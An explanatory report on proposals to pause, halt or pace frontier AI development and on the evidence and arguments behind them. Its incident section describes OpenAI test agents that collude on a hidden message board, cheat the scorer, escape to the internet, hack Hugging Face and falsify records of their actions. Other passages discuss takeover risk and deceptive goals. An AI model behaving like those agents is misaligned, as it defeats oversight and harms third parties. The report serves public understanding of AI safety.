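# Whether AI development can be paused, and what follows if companies and open-source developers proceed under light regulation

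## What it would mean to pause AI development

Companies build each new generation of artificial intelligence (AI) by training software on very large amounts of data, generally with more computing power than the one before. Pausing AI development means temporarily stopping some part of that work so that researchers can make the systems safer, governments can write rules for them, or the public can decide how far it wants them to go. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause of at least six months, though no company paused. It drew attention again in the summer of 2026, after AI agents (models that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps) broke into another company's servers during a test.

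The debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Few people in it want to stop all AI. Only a handful of companies can make a frontier model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, followed by xAI, now part of SpaceX, and Meta, along with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which let anyone download many of their models. Computing power is a rough measure of scale, and the research group Epoch AI counts it in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for xAI. The margins of error are too wide to be certain whether OpenAI or Google had more.

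### How developers make a frontier model

Developers and contract workers start by collecting text, images and code from across the internet, removing duplicates and harmful material, and putting the rest into a form a model can learn from. Much of this work is human labour.

In pre-training, the next stage, developers show the model billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, whenever it makes a mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote, pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations by Epoch AI's count, and the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Poleg, in *Frontier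 training power draw*, calculates from Epoch's data that a run of the largest kind draws more than 100 megawatts, roughly the electricity use of a small city. Epoch AI sees economic reasons for developers to keep runs under about nine months.

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but little practical use. In post-training, developers make it useful, largely through reinforcement learning, in which they set the model tasks, score its attempts and strengthen whatever led to high scores. This stage needs less computing power than pre-training but more staff, although machine-generated data is starting to replace some of the human work. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then deploy the model to their own employees or to customers, and continue to monitor how people use it and update it.

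A company or a government could interrupt this sequence at several points, with quite different results. A limit on large pre-training runs is the easiest to write down, because a regulator can state it as a number of operations. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent improvement increasingly to post-training and to the extra computing that models use while answering, so a developer that could not start a new pre-training run could still improve the models it has. Experiments would also continue. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

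Stopping reinforcement learning would more directly affect the source of recent gains, and OpenAI did this for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Customers would notice a stop to releases first, but the company could keep training stronger models and using them in-house, where outsiders see very little. Even a complete stop to research would leave many of the industry's machines running. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training and the other half to serve users.

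### Closed and open-weight release

Developers release models in two ways. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and modify them. People often call these models open-source, though strictly that term implies more than access to the weights.

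Whether a model is closed or open-weight matters for any pause because the developer of a closed model can withdraw it, add a filter or cut off a user after release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where no one is monitoring. The same freedom makes open weights valuable to researchers and to organisations with little money. Abilities also spread from both kinds of model through distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot directly advance the frontier, but it could let other developers catch up while the leaders paused.

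### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. In a June 2026 post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the end point, at which each version of the company's model Claude "could be built by the version before it, without human involvement."

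Part of this has already happened. Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, according to Fortune's (2026) report on the same post. Lines of code are a crude measure of research, and people still make the larger decisions. At OpenAI, staff set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, according to a September account in Fortune (2026). More than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once.

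The trend toward using AI models to build new ones makes it harder to separate using a model from developing one. If a company's current model writes the code and runs the experiments for its next model, using it inside the company is part of development. A pause that covered only new training runs, or only releases, would let that work continue.

### Pause, halt and pacing

A pause is a temporary stop to the training, testing or release of frontier models, by one developer or all. A halt has no fixed end, and its supporters usually want it to last until developers have shown that continuing is safe or until the public consents. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

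The best-known request for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, also published the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories want to halt work on AI far more capable than people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the fullest case for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

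| | Pause: the 2023 letter | Halt: the 2025 statement | Pacing: Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops | All developers working above the level of GPT-4 | Everyone | No one; frontier companies slow down |
| What stops | Training of more powerful systems | Development of superintelligence | Nothing outright; capabilities grow more slowly |
| For how long | At least six months | No end date | As long as each model's safety work takes |
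| When work goes on | After the period, which developers should use to agree on safety protocols | After broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support | Once companies have aligned and safeguarded their models and outside evaluators have confirmed it |

Much of the disagreement is about the conditions for continuing development. A pause with a fixed end date can expire before anyone has finished the work it was meant for. The statement's two conditions could keep a pause in place for decades, and it does not specify who would judge whether scientists have reached a consensus. Pacing depends on who decides what is adequate. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety bar, by choice or because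 they have to.

In the news, the terms "pause" and "pacing" overlap. Reuters' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) describes the September 2026 appeals by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as a call for a pause, although Amodei had ruled out stopping training. OpenAI presented its two-week stop as "pacing".

### The open letter of March 2023

The letter appeared on 22 March 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model, and gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Early signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make systems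 "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Research on making existing systems more accurate and trustworthy could continue.

The letter did not say how to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4", and critics asked for a measure. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published nine days after the letter, suggested training compute as a good proxy for power, so that a pause could apply to every run above some threshold. At the time, this covered very few companies. A threshold set at GPT-4 would cover far more today. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size every month. The Institute also conceded that the governance measures it wanted, such as new regulators and liability rules, would take longer than six months, but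 it hoped the pause would build the political will for them.

No developer paused. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said in an interview six months later that he had not expected an immediate pause (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). The letter's main aim was to let people question the speed of development without being taken for Luddites. By that measure it did fairly well, and Tegmark pointed to the Senate hearings that followed. Amodei still thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

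### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using exercises in which an agent must break into software and bring back a hidden code as proof. The model chiefly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Because the tests were internal, OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

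Some of the tasks were probably impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They found a way to exchange messages, looked together for ways to cheat, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

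The first public accounts of the attack on Hugging Face suggested that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The real number, about 700, came out on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had sent two staff to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also counts about 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

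The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), the agents had a cheat that worked for every exercise within the first four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, because they had concluded from a published paper that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This is a problem for anyone who relies on such records for oversight. A few agents read the message board and declined to join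 in.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. At the time, the company was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. The agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset and took full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Amodei notes that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with closed models, but their safety filters blocked the analysis of real attack code, so it did much of the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines.

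OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI connected it to its own tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests, but that claim rests on a retrospective test on a case the company had already studied closely.

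The outside investigation also has limits. The three researchers spent six days on the premises and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. These limits give little reason to doubt the broad findings, which OpenAI's own account supports.

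Anthropic and Meta disclosed autonomous hacks of their own around the same time. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that only OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test onto the open internet. The agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, and that timing matters as much to the argument about pausing as the damage does. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a part, but the main driver was the research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered that model.

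## The case for a global halt

People who want a worldwide stop to AI development worry chiefly about superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform every human at almost every mental task. Nobody has built such a system, and Andrea Miotti, the founder and head of the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban it before anyone does. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges them to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

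The best-known version of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. They mean the title almost literally, provided the builders use anything like today's methods and understanding of AI. In September, Soares (2026) repeated the call for immediate action in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*.

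The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers cannot yet make a superintelligent system reliably safe, and they will not learn how in time if work goes on as it is.
2. If such a system escaped human control, the damage could be worldwide and permanent.
3. As long as anyone is free to build superintelligence, competition will lead someone to build it before it is safe.
4. Therefore, only a prohibition that binds everyone removes the danger.

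### Why supporters believe the premises

Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic about safety because developers don't write a model's goals into it and can't reliably identify them afterwards. A model that behaves well in tests may therefore have goals that only partly match what its developers wanted. People can notice this problem in a weak model and retrain it, but a model much smarter than its overseers would have a reason to behave well until they could no longer stop it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) reports that the group's research scientists believe "an unprecedented catastrophe" will result if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

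The July incident supports part of this, because OpenAI's agents evaded its restrictions and some of them falsified records. But they were trying to pass a test, not to seize power, and people were able to stop them. ControlAI also points to weaknesses in the companies. In August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company soon afterwards dismantled the team that judges whether a model has reached such a level. That is troubling if true, though OpenAI could have moved the work to other staff.

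Supporters of a halt do not trust trial and error because they think a failure could be permanent. Engineers made aircraft and reactors safer by studying the ones that failed. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method would not work for superintelligence, because the first serious failure might leave nobody able to try again. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but they would have to succeed on their first attempt at a system that could overpower them.

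Supporters of a halt argue that competing companies keep releasing new models while warning of danger. In August, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to stand by their words. The letter quoted an earlier OpenAI promise to "halt further development" at a critical level of capability until it had strong safeguards. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI released its newest model, Astra, on 3 September, the same day Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

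The ban has to be global because the harm would cross borders. The UK's AI Security Institute does research and evaluates companies' models only with their consent. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that however good the institute's work is, it cannot protect Britain from a superintelligence built abroad. The commentary proposes that the UK first ban development on its own soil, then gather a coalition of states for a global ban.

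Supporters expect other governments to join out of self-interest. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that no country gains from an AI that could wipe out humanity. *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) offers the ozone layer as a precedent, since countries acted together quickly and the hole stopped growing. The comparison is only partly convincing, because industry could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and no government expected those chemicals to decide a war. A government also will not agree that building superintelligence is against its interest unless it believes that nobody can control it. If it thinks its own engineers could, it has a strong motive to build superintelligence first.

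### Which premise matters most

The case for a halt depends most on its claim about safety, particularly the part about time. Few people in the industry would say they could make a superintelligence safe today. The disagreement is about whether developers can learn how while they build stronger models. If they can, competition is still dangerous, but governments could manage it by setting a safe pace, and good engineering could prevent a permanent catastrophe. If they cannot, slowing the race would delay the catastrophe but not prevent it.

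The most common objection to this conclusion is that safety research can keep up if companies slow down. Others deny that superintelligence is coming soon, or at all. MIRI's researchers think it could arrive within a year or two and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away, but a sceptic can reject both estimates and see no urgent need for a ban. It is harder to believe that superintelligence is close and uncontrollable but that the damage can be contained.

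One can also accept all three premises and reject the conclusion. The step from "only a prohibition removes the danger" to "governments should impose one" assumes that they could enforce it and that it would do less harm than it prevents. MIRI has drafted a treaty to address enforcement. Whether a ban would do less harm than it prevents depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is. Yudkowsky and Soares regard it as close to certain, so they think almost any sacrifice is worthwhile. If the risk were one in ten, a ban could still be justified, but its supporters would have to weigh it against the cures and wealth people would give up.

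### Christiano's estimate of takeover risk

Paul Christiano puts the chance of AI systems taking over within the next year at roughly one in ten. Christiano heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center, helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published on 16 November 2026, he described the chance as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" and thought it significantly higher if developers moved at full speed without precautions. He also estimated a chance of about one in three that superintelligence will arrive within a year if the industry does not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

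A week earlier, in a series of lectures in Toronto, Christiano had called the risk of an AI takeover over three years "high". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put it at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover, Christiano means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that people would be no more able to stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. Even if they did not, he said, a takeover would more or less end human self-determination.

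These numbers are one expert's judgement, and no one can check them against past cases. But they show that a member of the board that oversees a leading developer, speaking as a private citizen, believes a permanent loss of control is possible and could come soon.

Christiano's own request is much narrower than a global halt that lasts until scientists agree on safety. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reasoning. Unsophisticated intruders recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. If the companies later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal the models or the methods and race ahead. Christiano expects the repairs to take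 at least some months and possibly six to twelve, and he admits that few people share his view. According to Wells, he also hopes that governments will slow AI development sharply, though even that would fall short of a global halt.

Christiano stops short of a ban even though he is not confident in today's safety methods. By Patel's account, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will work out the solution as they improve. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this plan because they think an AI clever enough to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust with it. Much of the disagreement between supporters of a short pause and supporters of a global ban is about whether people could safely use AI for that work.

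### What the proposals would stop

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is the shortest of the proposals. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it, "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Developers could keep making and selling other kinds of AI, and the institute says AI tools could do a great deal of good.

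Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe without building one. Some institution would then need permission to build it, probably a consortium of governments, which already control armies and police forces. Ball calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", according to the Marketing AI Institute. Supporters can reply that engineers often learn a good deal about a design before building it, by working out the theory and testing smaller versions. But supporters also argue that lessons from weaker systems may not hold for a superintelligence, which undermines this reply. If those lessons don't hold, scientists might never reach a consensus on safety, and a conditional ban would become permanent.

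A ban on superintelligence alone would also be hard to apply in practice, because developers find out what a model can do by training and testing it, and cannot tell in advance exactly which training run will produce superintelligence. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares want an international stop to all work on more capable general models. This would leave a margin for error but give up whatever benefits those models would have brought.

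Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has supported several versions of a halt. In March 2026, he and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Inspectors can detect a data centre under construction far more easily than a training run. But a limit on new data centres leaves existing ones running, and those are already large enough to train powerful models.

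The September bill, which Sanders wrote with Rep. Greg Casar of Texas, deals with the models directly. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI, which would last until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent anyone else from building superintelligence.

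The bill's broad definition covers systems that surpass human intelligence or could overthrow a government, as well as systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". Depending on how regulators interpret that last phrase, the permanent ban might apply to models well short of superintelligence. Unlike the 2025 statement, the bill as its sponsors announced it sets no conditions for lifting the ban.

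### What the public wants

In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The figure was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans, and the poll's margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Another 27% chose "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

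Other surveys show a similar general mood. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five that recruited respondents at random, and in all of them more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In the largest, a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. In a separate poll in September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of the respondents, 38% were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned. Because the question includes "could potentially", even someone who thinks the danger is remote could reasonably choose "somewhat".

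None of those questions mentions a ban. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may only want stricter testing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, reporting on a September poll, says Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

Support for a ban looks stronger when pollsters ask about superintelligence itself. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the organisers of the 2025 statement found 64% agreed with it and 5% backed the status quo. The match with AP-NORC's 64% is a coincidence, since the questions were different. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) gives a similar figure for the September bill. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence.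 These results can be consistent with the CBS poll, because a person can want ordinary AI to continue and still oppose superintelligence.

They are weaker evidence than the AP-NORC poll, though, because the statement's organisers were testing their own proposal, and a voter who likes the Sanders bill may like the new regulator more than the ban. Politicians do not yet treat the support as solid. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found likely Democratic presidential candidates avoiding the question in August.

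A global halt would also need support outside the United States, where people are more hopeful about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. Someone who likes today's AI might still support a ban on superintelligence, but campaigners cannot assume that people everywhere share Americans' worry.

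## The case for slowing down without stopping

In the second half of 2026, several companies that build frontier models argued for slowing development without stopping it, which is roughly what Americans told the CBS pollsters they wanted. OpenAI had already called in June for coordinated action "including slowing frontier development when needed", The Decoder reported. In the same post, OpenAI listed among its goals an automated AI researcher, which would speed up development.

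### The employees' statement of July 2026

In July, employees of the leading companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 of them have signed. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they do not name specific tools.

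Their reasoning is mostly about competition. The companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, so society may need more time. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has a way to slow everyone at once. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

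Many of the signatories are senior, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. The statement asks only for the option of slowing down, so people who disagree about whether to use it could all sign. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that these employees wanted a slowdown in July.

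### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei and his co-founders started Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could succeed commercially and push its rivals to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In September, he wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that companies must also improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

The first is speed. He writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because models are increasingly able to help build their successors.

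His other reason is the July attack on Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable group of agents that disregarded instructions in the same way could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months, such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asks every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it, since Anthropic and others have had similar but less severe incidents.

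OpenAI describes the trend toward automated research more cautiously. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, reports that the company's agents can perform some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, but writes that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today". Amodei writes that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen". The two accounts are compatible, because Lehane means a process that runs without people and Amodei means one in which AI does a growing share of the work. The argument about pacing depends only on that growing share, because if agents already shorten each round of research, the time to check each new model shrinks well before people leave the process entirely.

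### Why slow down now and not in 2023

Amodei's objection to the pause proposed in 2023 was that nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

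Amodei thinks current models are different because researchers can now observe the problems they are trying to solve. The July incident supports this, since it taught investigators how agents collude, cheat and falsify records, which they could hardly have learned from GPT-4. He believes an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. The delay would also give the public more time to decide how it wants people to use AI.

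Supporters of a global halt could use the bacteria comparison against Amodei. If superintelligence differs from today's models as much as today's models differ from those of 2023, researchers may learn little about it from experiments on today's models. Amodei's plan requires only that developers learn enough from each generation to make the next one safe. For those lessons to carry over, the steps between generations have to stay small. That is a reason to limit the speed of development, but it also means the plan depends heavily on the limit holding.

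### The three steps

Amodei's first step is for every frontier company to take in embedded evaluators, outside experts with continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Examining training would have mattered in July, because OpenAI never planned to release the model most responsible for the attack, so a test before release would have missed it.

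Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor, among other things, how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outsiders would need figures like these to tell whether a company had kept a promise to slow down.

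The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some kinds of agreement would be legally difficult and would need government support. The third step is for the United States and other democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments where possible. In November, he described this as working with China on safety while keeping export controls. The steps need not happen in order, and Amodei expects some to be much harder than others.

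Two other executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, had responded favourably to the plan by 17 September, within days of its publication. OpenAI had been moving in the same direction. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). Three days later, Lehane wrote that the company should put certain safety standards first if it could not meet them without slowing the growth of capabilities.

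### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines US legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, have them tested and audited, and allow embedded evaluators. A speed limit would keep recursive self-improvement from running its full course, and the fifth principle is to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Congress has passed little so far, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects legislation to have better prospects when Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

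The speed limit, the most concrete of the new ideas, would require a company that finishes a new frontier model to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

If AI became so good at research that it could produce a successor almost immediately, a 90-day wait would limit self-improvement to at most about four rounds a year, a 60-day wait to six, and a 14-day wait to 26. As long as developers need months to train each model, even a 90-day wait would slow them only moderately. The limit would matter most if automation shortened the cycle to weeks, as Amodei fears.

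A law would also have to define what counts as a new model. A company could use post-training to upgrade an existing model in many small steps and argue that none of them started a new waiting period. The wait is useful only if somebody examines the model in the meantime, which is one reason the speed limit needs the embedded evaluators.

Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable." He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they could not. These reasons bear more on whether a pause is desirable than on whether it is feasible. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the third, so they disagree with Amodei primarily about safety, rather than about China or the economy.

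### OpenAI's limits on capability

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, on the same day as Amodei's sequel. Altman and Brockman write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going past each threshold.

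Unlike Amodei's speed limit, OpenAI's rule limits the level of capability itself. Amodei's rule limits how quickly one model can help produce another, so it would let capabilities rise indefinitely as long as developers kept to the schedule. If nobody could demonstrate the safeguards, OpenAI's limit would stay where it was, and the proposal would amount to a halt above that level. Altman and Brockman seem to accept this, since they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control.

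They also write that even if developers gave an AI exactly the right goals, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). On this view, progress in alignment, the work of giving AI the goals its developers intend, would not be enough to justify building arbitrarily powerful systems.

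The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Monitoring at OpenAI includes reading the full record of an agent's work, along with the "chain of thought" in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts. This is a sensible place to start because many other safeguards rely on monitoring, and a company that cannot see what its agents are doing will not know when to stop them. But a good test would have to catch agents that tamper with the evidence, as some did in July.

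### How perplexity works

OpenAI wants companies to express their limits partly in terms of perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Suppose a test sentence begins "The bank approved her" and continues "loan last week". Before each new word, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Say it gives "loan" a probability of 1/2, "last" 1/8 and "week" 1/4.

Multiplying the three gives 1/64. The cube root of that, because there are three words, is 1/4, which is the model's average probability for the correct word. Perplexity is the inverse of this average, so here it is 4. The model was about as unsure as someone choosing each time among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would score 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. In general, for N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

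perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. A perplexity of 4 is a loss of about 1.39, and a perplexity of 2 is a loss of about 0.69. Real models predict fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If that is right, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, tracks the underlying ability more directly than a test of any particular skill. Altman and Brockman call it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

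Perplexity also has an advantage over training compute, the measure that most proposed thresholds use. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on compute would miss those gains, but perplexity would reflect them because it measures the result of training rather than the resources used.

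OpenAI published its own scores on 22 November, although they give competitors a clearer idea of where the company stands. The scores are its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of about 2.7), and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1), according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

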